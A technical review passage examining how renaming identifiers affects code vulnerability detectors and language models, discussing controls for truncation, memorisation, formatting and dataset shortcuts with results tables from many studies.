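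Numbering the lines raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the comment-free contracts from 0.056 to 0.410. Most of what looked like a failure to recognise vulnerabilities was trouble with counting lines. Anyone who asks a model to locate a flaw should number the lines or ask it to quote the flawed line.

### Names as a route to memorised code

Alves and Henriques also note that SmartBugs has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen the contracts and their labels in training. Le and colleagues looked for this kind of memory directly, using a task unrelated to security. They gave models a program and an input and asked what the program would output. Names can't affect the right answer, so a model that traces the code step by step doesn't need them.

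The researchers used only the more complex programs from two collections, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. They renamed the identifiers in four ways, using numbered placeholders such as var1, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that misdescribe the code. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the 96 LiveCodeBench programs, averaged over five runs.

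| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Placeholders lowered the four models' scores by about seven points on average, and look-alike strings lowered them by about 14. Neither kind of name carries any meaning, so the difference most likely comes from the difficulty of telling variables apart. The contrast was larger for DeepSeek V3 on the 37 ClassEval programs, where its score fell from 90.0 to 89.8 with unrelated terms and to 69.3 with look-alike strings. Strings of random letters and digits, like those in Xiao Li's experiment, may also be harder to tell apart than VAR0 and VAR1, which may explain part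 of any fall in scores.

Misleading names barely affected GPT-4o here, but misleading function names misled most models in Wu and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a model can work out a program's output one line at a time, whereas a judgement about safety leaves more room for names to influence the answer.

To test for memorisation, Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs that lead to different outputs from the published ones. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily match those by luck. They then counted the programs for which a model gave the old output, which was now wrong. With the original names, GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench programs and Llama 4 Maverick on nine. With look-alike strings, the count fell to five for each model, and with misleading names it fell to two for GPT-4o and three for Llama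 4 Maverick.

A model that answers a new question with the published answer to an old one has recognised the program, and Le and colleagues conclude that names help it do so. The counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench, so the behaviour varies between models. Still, the result is direct evidence that renaming can lower a score on public code simply by making a program harder to recognise. Models gave a few old answers even after renaming, so a high score on code with placeholder names doesn't rule out memorisation.

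### Stripped programs and newer models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in real open-source projects and reverse-engineer exploits for closed-source software. Ullah and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that language models needed further advances before they could serve as general security assistants is therefore out of date as a description of what models can do.

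The closed-source work is relevant because companies usually ship such programs as stripped binaries, meaning compiled code without the names of its functions and variables. A decompiler can turn a binary back into something like C, but it has to make up the names. For `greet_user`, the result might look like this:

```c
void sub_401136(char *a1)
{
    char v1[16];

    strcpy(v1, a1);
    printf("Welcome back, %s\n", v1);
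}
```

This is close to the placeholder version. The string survives because the program uses it when it runs, and the names of library functions often survive because the program needs them to find those functions in a separate file. Larger programs lose much more, including comments, many types and some of the original structure. *VulDec*, a paper on finding flaws in binaries, reports that detectors built for source code tend to do worse or fail on decompiled code. Missing names are only one possible cause.

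According to the security vendor Penligent, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rebuild plausible source code from a stripped binary, then told it to look for vulnerabilities using both the rebuilt source and the original binary. Success under those conditions shows that a strong model can find at least some flaws without the programmer's names, but measuring how much the names would have helped requires testing the model on the same code with and without them. A model that rebuilds source code may also supply its own names as it works out what each part does, so it may still be using names when it looks for the flaw.

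The best evidence that stronger models depend less on names comes from code translation, not vulnerability detection. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate plain and altered versions of short programs into Python, then ran the results to see whether they worked. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of the plain programs and 90.0% of the altered ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, while the older Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. The figures for altered programs pool five kinds of change, two of which are renaming. Success at translation also doesn't show that a model can find flaws, because it can copy an overflow into the translation without detecting it.

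So the older percentages are a poor guide to today's strongest models. Tests of any model, however capable, can still be distorted if it answers yes too often, changes its answers between runs, or reads the label in a comment. Models probably depend less on names than they did for flaws that are visible in the code, such as an unchecked copy, but the drop in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score suggests that the dependence hasn't disappeared.

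A paired test of the leading closed models would be more informative than another test of older models. Alves and Henriques left out the leading closed models because running their full set of experiments on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost more than $2,000. Comparing only the two comment-free versions of each contract, with numbered lines, would take far fewer runs.

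## Finding out why a score fell

A lower score on placeholder code has four possible causes. The model may have used a lexical shortcut, which the test is meant to reveal. But the replacement may also have broken the code, removed evidence the task needs, or produced text unlike the model's training data. Any of these could explain LineVul's lower score on Big-Vul. Each cause has its own control, an extra comparison that helps separate it from the others.

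| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The replacement broke the code | Score a detector that can't read names. Its results shouldn't change. |
| The task needs the words | Repeat the test on cases where the rest of the code settles the answer. |
| The model used a shortcut | Move names from vulnerable functions to safe ones and see whether the answers follow. |
| The text is unfamiliar | Make an equally odd change that leaves the names alone, or train a second model on placeholder code. |

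Broken code is the cause to rule out first, because the other controls mean little if the labels no longer fit the programs.

### A detector that can't read names

Parsing, comparing and compiling the altered code catches many errors before the test, and the scores can help find others. If a detector's input contains no names, correct renaming can't affect its answers, so any change in its score must come from something else.

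*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (Chiu, 2026) tested such a detector, though not as a control, on functions from two projects, QEMU and the media library FFmpeg. One simple statistical model used only five measurements of each function: the number of lines, the number of tokens, the number of parameters, the depth of nested braces and the approximate number of branches. The other models used the words in the code, either alone or with other features. For the renaming test, Chiu used a text search instead of a parser to replace every word that wasn't on a list of keywords with the token `ID`.

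| Model | Both projects, original | Both projects, renamed | Unseen project, original | Unseen project, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| Single tokens | 0.634 | 0.525 | 0.423 | 0.444 |
| Single tokens and pairs | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Measurements, tokens and pairs | 0.642 | 0.549 | 0.436 | 0.458 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well a model ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones. Random ranking would score about 0.456 in the first two columns and 0.426 in the last two.

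Chiu concludes that names help the models rank functions from familiar projects, and suggests that removing them helps on an unseen project because they no longer mislead the models. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the measurements-only model shows it too, and that model doesn't use names. Its score fell by 0.088, about four fifths of the largest fall in the table. Swapping one word for another shouldn't alter any of the five measurements, so the replacement probably changed more than names. Perhaps the keyword list left out a word such as `case`, which would lower the count of branches.

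A tester can use this control without training a model. A script can compare the number of lines, tokens, braces and parameters in each pair of functions and flag any pair that differs for inspection. It also helps to read some of the functions on which the model's answer changed, especially where a replaced string may have contained the flaw.

### When the task needs the names

Shen and colleagues built Face/Off to measure how much models depend on names when the program's behaviour stays the same. They compared the original names with three replacements: names with similar meanings, placeholders such as func0 and var0, and confusing names taken from unrelated code.

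They used four tasks. A model had to decide whether a description matched some code, find the code that fitted a description, summarise code in one sentence, or complete a partly written function. These are the results for OpenAI's models, GPT-4o-mini on three tasks and Text-embedding-3 on code search:

| Task | Measure | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Accuracy (%) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
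| Search | Mean reciprocal rank | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summary | Word overlap with a human summary | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion | Solutions that pass the tests (%) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 100 if the right code always comes first in the search results and 50 if it always comes second.

The first three tasks link code to a description of its purpose, and good names help to express that purpose. A lower score without them therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on names when it shouldn't. Completion depends more on the operations already in the function, and placeholders lowered scores less on that task. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score rose from 86.2% to 89.4%.

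Shen and colleagues added a control to find out what happens when names aren't needed. Models had to work out the type of a Python variable, meaning the kind of value it holds. The researchers chose 317 variables from 217 projects whose types followed from the surrounding code. After `x = []`, for instance, `x` holds a list whatever its name is. They removed type annotations and other direct clues, then changed only the name of each variable being tested.

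| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Placeholder | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Confusing | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points from the original, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with confusing names than with placeholders, the opposite of what would be expected if names misled the model.

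The control supports the idea that names matter less when the code already contains the answer. But it is a gentler test than the main ones because it changes only one name, while they change every eligible local name. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right. None of the Face/Off tasks is vulnerability detection, and the models are older, so the numbers can't be applied to a current vulnerability detector.

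The same kind of control would work for vulnerabilities. A tester could separate flaws that can be established from the function's code alone, such as copying 32 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, from those that depend on what a name like `is_admin` or `check_length` means. If the score falls only for the second group, the likely cause is lost evidence, and supplying the body of `check_length` should restore some of the score. If it falls for the first group too, the tester has to look for another cause.

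### Moving the names to see whether the answers follow

Confusing names allow a more direct test for shortcuts. Shen and colleagues gave models a piece of code and asked them to choose between its correct description and a description of the code that the confusing names came from. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
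| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Placeholders hardly affected the last three models, but confusing names led them to choose the wrong description in about a quarter of their answers. Unfamiliar text can't easily explain this, since the confusing names were ordinary words that programmers had chosen.

The same three models had lost between five and nine points with placeholders when tested on whether a single description matched. Nearly all of that loss came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of them with the original names and 59.5% with placeholders, while still rejecting every wrong one. Apparently it could still tell which of two descriptions fitted better, but was less likely to accept one on its own. Renaming may similarly lower the scores a vulnerability detector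 gives to functions, as may have happened with *LLMxCPG* on SVEN. If the detector still ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones as well as before, a lower threshold would recover most of the missed flaws.

A tester could swap names between vulnerable and safe functions. Suppose `pixel` and `scanline` are correlated with the label "vulnerable" in the training data. If the detector labels a safe text parser "vulnerable" once its variables have those names, it is using a shortcut. The tester should also give the parser names from another safe function, because any badly fitting name might make the model misclassify it. The test should exclude names that suggest whether code is safe, such as `checked_length`, since a careful reader would also take them into account.

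Names can also help a model recognise a memorised program, which inflates benchmark scores, as Le and colleagues warn. Repeating the test on code written after the model's training will reveal this, but moving names between functions may not.

### Text that looks unfamiliar

A detector may do badly on placeholder code just because it does badly on any unusual text, whether or not it relies on names.

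Li and colleagues measured this by changing the code's layout, which leaves every name in place. They trained each detector on code in the format its makers had used, then tested it on three layouts: the original, one without tabs and extra spaces, and one without line breaks either. Detectors generally did best on the layout they had trained on. PDBERT, which had trained on code with line breaks, scored about 6.9% lower without them. In the same study, replacing names and strings lowered scores by an average of one point. So a change that has almost nothing to do with a flaw can lower a score more than removing all the descriptive words.

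In C, a comment that starts with `//` runs to the end of the line, so deleting the line break in this test turns the code after it into part of the comment. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid this by removing comments first.

Shen and colleagues used a similar control, adding a block of code that never runs and leaving the names unchanged. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, a bigger drop than with placeholders (the paper gives both 7 and 11 points). The three other models lost less than one point from the extra block. A general sensitivity to unusual code could therefore explain GPT-3.5-turbo's loss with placeholders, but probably not the other models' losses.

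### What fits into a short window

Placeholders can also change how much of a function the model reads. Many small detectors accept at most 512 tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols), and the software cuts off the rest. Li and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. In 1,473 pairs, or 27%, the part that fitted was the same in both versions because the repair came after the cut. For these pairs, the detector gets identical text with opposite labels in both training and testing.

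To reduce the problem, they shortened the functions by keeping only lines with calls, arrays, pointers or arithmetic, and the lines connected to them by data or control flow, up to the limit. Small detectors trained and tested on these extracts did 4% better on average.

Renaming changes the number of tokens in a function, which moves the point where truncation cuts it off. A long name like `untrusted_name` might take three tokens and PARAM0 only two, so a function with descriptive names gets shorter. A function full of short names gets longer, because `i` takes one token and VAR12 might take three. Replacing a long error message with STRING0 can remove a dozen tokens.

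Suppose a flaw is at token 530, just past the detector's input limit. If placeholders shorten the code before it by 8%, the flaw moves to about token 488, which is within the limit. In another function, placeholders might lengthen the code before a flaw by 8%, moving it from token 490 to about 529, past the limit. The detector's answer for either function could change even if it doesn't use names at all.

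In *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection*, preprocessing cut the average function from 374 tokens to 300. This preprocessing also removed comments and extra spaces, so placeholders alone would have saved less. Only 5.48% of the original functions exceeded the study's 1,024-token limit, so length is a smaller concern there than for a 512-token model.

Counting the tokens in both versions with the model's own tokenizer shows which functions fit completely both times. If the drop disappears when the comparison is repeated on only those functions, truncation probably caused it.

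### Training on both kinds of code

A four-way design shows whether a detector could manage without the names if it were trained without them. The tester trains one copy on original code and another on placeholder code, then tests each copy on both. The balanced accuracies below are invented to show the main patterns. Each column heading gives the training code before the arrow and the test code after it.

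| Original → original | Original → placeholders | Placeholders → original | Placeholders → placeholders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 74% | 74% | The code contains enough evidence without names, but the first copy relied on them |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 74% | Each copy copes only with the kind of text it trained on |
| 75% | 60% | 61% | 61% | The names held information that the detector couldn't replace |
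| 75% | 74% | 74% | 75% | Names made little difference |
| 70% | 62% | 75% | 76% | Names distracted the detector during training |

The third pattern is ambiguous because the names might be real evidence or a shortcut that also works on the test set, whose functions come from the same projects as the training data. Testing on unseen projects helps to distinguish the two, since project-specific names are of little use elsewhere, while a name like `is_admin` usually means the same thing in any project.

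The second pattern may also be hard to spot. Both copies start from a model pre-trained on code with ordinary names, so original code is always closer to the second copy's full training data than placeholder code is to the first copy's.

Shen and colleagues tested all four combinations on code summarisation. The scores measure word overlap with a human summary, and the last column shows how much of the drop disappeared when the model trained on placeholders.

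| Model | Original → original | Original → placeholders | Placeholders → original | Placeholders → placeholders | Drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.75 | 18.49 | 15.83 | 36% |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.75 | 20.85 | 19.24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 | 13.63 | 20.73 | 17.87 | 49% |

Training on placeholders recovered between a third and a half of the loss, so part of the original drop came from the training data and not from missing information. The rest probably reflects what names contribute to a summary, since even the models trained on placeholders did better with real names. When trained on a mixture of both kinds of code, CodeT5 scored 22.68 on original code and 19.28 on placeholders, each slightly higher than the version trained only on that kind of code.

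However, a recovered score doesn't prove that a detector has learned to recognise flaws. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six detectors with 11 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour. When they made the same change to the training and test code, the detectors regained 69.0% of the lost score on one dataset and 66.2% on another. When the two changes differed, the detectors scored even lower than they had with unchanged training code, because they had adapted to the particular change they were trained on.

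A tester can guard against this with a third test set that uses random names that are easy to tell apart. If a detector trained on VAR0 and VAR1 fails on this set, it has learned to rely on those specific placeholders.

### Detectors that never see the names

Groppe and colleagues trained and tested detectors on code without variable names and compared them with detectors that used ordinary code. Both kinds read each function as a graph. The table gives the results for graphs based on the syntax tree alone.

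| Dataset | Share vulnerable | Accuracy, with names | Accuracy, without | F1, with names | F1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium and Debian | 7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 30.2% | 45.0% |
| FFmpeg and QEMU | 44% | 55.4% | 60.4% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| VDISC | 46% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 79.9% |

The detectors without names did better in all six comparisons. When the researchers added control flow and data flow to the graphs, F1 rose on every dataset again, but accuracy on FFmpeg and QEMU fell from 58.4% to 57.0%. The accuracy gain on Chromium and Debian means little, because labelling every function safe would give about 93% accuracy. The strongest evidence of an improvement comes from VDISC.

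Besides removing names, Groppe and colleagues removed the values of numbers and strings, replaced array sizes with N, and linked each variable to its declaration. They also changed how each node in the graph was described. The ordinary detectors averaged the tokens of the code at that node, while the new ones used three labels for its class, name and data type. Any of these changes could have raised the score. Testing a version of the three labels that keeps variable names would isolate the effect of the names. The paper describes such a version but gives no results for it.

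Removing array sizes makes the result harder to interpret, because a detector can't check many overflows without them. A higher score may mean the detector got better at recognising broad patterns in the dataset. The researchers also trained each model from ten random starting points and reported the one with the best F1, so all the scores look better than those from a typical run.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. *SCoPE* (Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues, 2024) used a tool of the same name to replace names and strings and remove comments, then trained three models on each version of the code. CodeBERT's F1 went from 52% to 51%, while CodeGPT stayed at 49% and NatGen at 53%. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and accuracy was also between 49% and 53%, so the models were doing little better than guessing and had learned almost nothing that they could lose when the names were replaced.

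*Evaluating LLaMA 3.2* reports an F1 of 62% for a model trained and tested on original code and 63% with the same preprocessing. It suggests that shorter functions or the absence of misleading names may have helped. One point is too little to support either explanation, especially as a new version of the tool later produced the same gain, even though both versions replaced names. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Faster Code Preprocessing for Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2025) switched to this new version, SCoPE2, which can process code with macros, and F1 rose from 66% to 67%.

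These studies cover only two of the four combinations because they trained and tested each model on the same kind of code. They can show whether a detector can work without names, but not how removing names affects a detector trained on ordinary code.

SCoPE2 can also replace names just before the code goes to a detector. Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, used it this way to stop attackers from hiding a flaw by renaming variables. If two functions differ only in the names the tool replaces, the detector receives the same text for both, so the difference can't affect its output.

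Gonçalves warns that adding this step can make a detector trained on ordinary names much worse, so the training had three stages. Meta pre-trained the model on ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tuned it on placeholder code, and Gonçalves trained it further on code with half of the variable names replaced and other changes, such as added unused code and rewritten loops.

With the extra step, the final detector's F1 on altered code fell from 65% to 63% and its accuracy fell from 65% to 64%, a difference of about ten functions in a test set of 1,000. If the drop is real, the missing names may have held useful evidence, or the last stage of training may have made code without any names less familiar to the detector. Repeating that stage with every name replaced would help distinguish between these explanations.

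## Finding out why a score held steady

Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of 85% on code written after its training, and keeps that score when placeholders replace the names. If it also gives the same answer on nearly every function, its answers can't depend much on the names. The code still contains keywords, operators, numbers and library calls in their original order, and a flaw usually consists of these. If the labels are right, the natural conclusion is that the detector has recognised the flaws themselves.

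*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* reports an early test of ChatGPT that supports this reasoning. ChatGPT first found the overflow in a program that uses `strcpy` to copy a command-line argument into a five-character buffer. A second version replaced `strcpy` with a custom copying function and used meaningless names for that function, its parameters and the buffer, so that the faulty line read `abc(xyz, argv[1])`. ChatGPT still explained correctly that the loop inside `abc` copies characters without checking the size of the buffer, so it can't have been searching for `strcpy` or a telling variable name. But the test used a single textbook example and didn't include a repaired version.

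The same reasoning fails for the six fine-tuned detectors that Risse and Böhme tested. Renaming a function or its parameters changed the detectors' accuracy by roughly one percentage point or less, but on average they did worse than guessing at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

### Neutral names and loaded names

A name like VAR0 rarely appears in ordinary training code, so a detector is unlikely to have learned to associate it with either label. The detector may ignore such a name and still respond to names that were common in the vulnerable or safe code it was trained on.

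Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned three small code models on Big-Vul and on Devign, a collection of functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. They listed the variable names that appeared only in vulnerable or only in safe training functions, and ranked them by frequency. In the test code, they replaced variable names in vulnerable functions with names from the safe list, and vice versa. For comparison, they tried random names. The figures are F1 scores.

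| Detector and dataset | Original names | Random names | Opposite class, 100 most frequent | Opposite class, 5 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
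| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Replacing variable names with random ones changed none of the three scores on Devign, but replacing them with names from the opposite class lowered all three. A tester who tried only random names would have wrongly concluded that variable names don't matter to these detectors.

One of the functions comes from FFmpeg and has a memory leak on record, meaning that the program fails to release memory it no longer needs:

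```c
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)
{
    FFTContext *s = av_malloc(sizeof(*s));

    if (s && ff_fft_init(s, nbits, inverse))
        av_freep(&s);
    return s;
}
```

CodeBERT gave this function a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. When Rahman and colleagues renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 0.23. Neither set of names suggests a leak to a human reader, but CodeBERT had learned to associate the names with one label or the other.

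A placeholder test could easily have missed this. Detectors of this kind turn a score into a probability *p*, and the score corresponds to the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.95 is a score of about 2.9, and 0.23 is about −1.2. If the original names raised the score as much as the new ones lowered it, placeholders with no association would leave it halfway between, at about 0.85, which is a probability of 0.70. The detector would still call the function vulnerable, even though names can reverse its answer.

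The example doesn't show that CodeBERT's first answer was justified. The function frees the memory if setup fails and returns it to the caller if setup succeeds. Any leak must therefore depend on code elsewhere, for example if `ff_fft_init` allocates memory and then fails without freeing it.

CodeBERT also used the names of called functions as clues. When Rahman and colleagues inserted calls typical of the opposite class into code that never runs, its F1 fell to 0.52 on Devign and 0.10 on Big-Vul.

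### How far the worst case applies to ordinary code

Names in ordinary code aren't chosen to mislead a particular detector, so the lowest scores in the table are closer to what a detector would score against an attacker with access to the training data. The scores with random names are probably a better guide to how it would do on a new project with an unfamiliar vocabulary. On a project whose vocabulary happens to resemble the safe training code, its score would fall somewhere between the two.

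The lowest scores are also in some doubt, because a list of five names can't give every variable a different name in a function with more than five, and the description of the test doesn't explain how such functions were handled. If two variables were given the same name, the program's behaviour may have changed. The list of 100 names largely avoids this problem, and all three detectors still scored between 0.07 and 0.12 lower with it than with random names on Big-Vul. On Devign, only UniXcoder's score fell much.

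Rahman and colleagues also built a remedy, CausalVul, and its results suggest roughly how much the shortcuts hurt performance on ordinary code. During training, the detector receives surface features from a second function that has the same label and shares many names. When it classifies new code, it averages its prediction over 40 randomly chosen second functions, so that no single set of names has much influence. The version that targets variable names raised CodeBERT's F1 on unaltered code from 0.61 to 0.65 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.40 on Big-Vul. Several versions also improved CodeBERT by 7 to 10 points when it was trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign.

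These gains suggest that shortcuts do some harm even when nobody chooses names to mislead, although the extra layers and training could explain part of the improvement. Against the most misleading names, the same version raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.52 to 0.58 on Devign, but only from 0.22 to 0.23 on Big-Vul, where most of the damage from those names remained.

An earlier paper, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, compared nonsense names with misleading ones and found much smaller differences. It used GraphCodeBERT for code search and for clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The results below are for Java and give mean reciprocal rank for search and F1 for clone detection. "Shuffled" names are real names moved to the wrong place, such as `aes_encryption` for a sorting function.

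| Task | Names replaced | Original | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | Variables | 70.4% | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Code search | Variables, functions and calls | 70.4% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Clone detection | Variables | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Clone detection | Variables, functions and calls | 94.9% | 86.8% | 84.8% |

The paper concludes that shuffled names can mislead models, and *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) still cites it for that finding. But the researchers trained a separate model on each kind of renamed code, so each model could learn to ignore the names in its data. Rahman and colleagues changed only the test code, so their study is a better test of whether suggestive names sway an existing detector.

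### Style as a clue

Renaming leaves many other clues in place. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) lists three features that can differ between vulnerable and safe training code without causing a flaw: coding style, control flow and naming. Control flow can be a clue because projects divide work among functions differently.

One example comes from PHP's source code, where a function converts a value to a number without checking its type. LineVul correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but it gave the most weight to a line that fills a small table with zeros. The tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}` on that line had occurred together 198 times in vulnerable training functions and only 67 times in safe ones. Renaming every variable in the function would leave those braces unchanged.

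To measure such effects, Imgrund and colleagues altered the Big-Vul test functions in several ways. They reformatted the code in standard styles. In a second set of versions, they also removed comments and replaced variable names with random letters. The obfuscated versions went further, with renamed functions, unnecessary statements and numbers written in unusual ways. These are some of the balanced accuracies, using the style of the LLVM compiler project for the reformatted column:

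| Detector | Original | Reformatted | Reformatted and renamed, no comments | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 93.1% | 58.7% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| LineVul, trained on uniformly formatted code | 83.6% | 68.2% | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| LineVul, trained on tokens separated by spaces | 65.2% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| ReVeal, which reads code as a graph | 63.6% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 50.5% |
| CGIN, a graph model trained to ignore irrelevant parts | 61.6% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |

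Reformatting, which changes no names, lowered LineVul's score by 34 points. Renaming variables and removing comments together lowered it by about eight more. The experiment didn't test renaming alone, so it can't separate the effect of names from that of comments. The eight points may also understate their combined effect, because LineVul was only about nine points above chance after reformatting.

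### The confounding effect

Imgrund and colleagues summarise a detector's sensitivity in one number, the confounding effect *c*:

*c* = (Σ *P*(*a*) × *M*(*a*) − *M*₀) / *M*₀

*M*₀ is the score on the original code, *M*(*a*) is the score on the altered version *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the weight of that version. A language model supplies the weights, which add up to 1, by estimating how likely each version is as code, so natural-looking versions count for more.

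For example, if LineVul is tested on just two altered versions of the code, with a weight of 0.8 for the reformatted version and 0.2 for the renamed one, the weighted average is 0.8 × 58.7 + 0.2 × 50.4 = 57.0. The confounding effect is then (57.0 − 93.1) / 93.1 = −0.39, a loss of 39%.

A value near zero means the score held steady, not that the detector is good. The formula also understates some losses because it divides by the whole score, including the 50% that guessing alone would achieve. A detector that falls from 60% to 50% has lost all its ability to find flaws, but its *c* is only −17%. Dividing by the advantage over guessing instead gives −100% for that detector and −84% for LineVul in the example.

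In the comparison of remedies, the version of LineVul least affected by reformatting was not the most accurate on new code. Training on tokens separated by spaces, which removes line breaks and indentation, made LineVul almost unaffected by reformatting. Training on uniformly formatted code left a larger confounding effect. But on functions from Chromium and Debian that were not in the training data, the version trained on uniform formatting had a balanced accuracy of 64%, against 55% for the one trained on separated tokens and 50% for ordinary LineVul.

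### Counting words and variables

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word occurs in a function. These counts don't record word order, so the classifier can't distinguish a length check before a copy from one after it.

| Dataset and measure | Word counts only | Best published detector |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
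| Devign, F1 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Word counts were enough for a score that looks excellent on Big-Vul but did badly on DiverseVul, so how well this shortcut works depends on the dataset. The researchers note that they haven't proved other detectors use it. The counted words included names, so replacing names with placeholders would remove part of the evidence but leave keywords and library calls.

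Risse and colleagues also inspected 300 functions that the three datasets label vulnerable. Only 151 contained a vulnerability, and for every one of those, the correct label depended on code outside the function. By this strict standard, even `greet_user` would depend on its context. Still, the finding makes a very high score on isolated functions suspicious, whether or not the score holds after renaming.

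Even simpler features can score nearly as well as language models. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 code measurements, including the number of loops, pointer operations and local variables. Its F1 on PrimeVul was 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned language models. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the classifier's score. Correctly renaming variables doesn't change any of the 23 measurements, so it wouldn't change the classifier's score either.

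Li and colleagues found an average drop of only one point in their abstraction test. Two of the models they tested, UniXcoder and PDBERT, may rely partly on similar information. Weissberg and colleagues compared versions of the same functions before and after real commits. Changes in the 23 measurements explained 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. They explained almost nothing for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about seven billion parameters each. The researchers interpret the results for the smaller models as a causal effect. But a real commit also changes what the code does, so a detector that responded to the code's behaviour could produce some of the same pattern.

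### When a score has little to lose

GPT-4o had an F1 of 5.3% in the same study, and random guessing had 4.4%. Renaming could hardly have lowered a score like that.

On Devign, F1 can hide the problem because 46% to 53% of the functions are labelled vulnerable, depending on the published figure. A program that flagged every function would therefore have an F1 between 0.63 and 0.69. No Devign score in Rahman and colleagues' table is above 0.63, so a steady F1 of 0.61 is weak evidence of anything. Their detectors weren't necessarily guessing, though, since Risse and Böhme measured accuracies of 65% to 69% for the same three models on Devign.

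Gains and losses can also cancel out, because neutral names remove misleading hints along with helpful ones. A vulnerable function becomes easier to catch if its old names resembled those in safe training code, and harder to catch if they resembled those in vulnerable training code. If these groups are about the same size, recall stays the same even though the detector was using names, but counting the answers that changed reveals the cancellation.

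### Telling a flaw from its fix

Renaming changes the words and keeps the flaw, so the right answer stays the same. A fix removes the flaw but keeps most of the words, so the right answer changes. Here is how three imaginary detectors would respond to `greet_user` and to the repaired version that returns early when the name is too long:

| What the detector looks for | Flawed | Flawed, placeholders | Fixed | Fixed, placeholders |
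|---|---|---|---|---|
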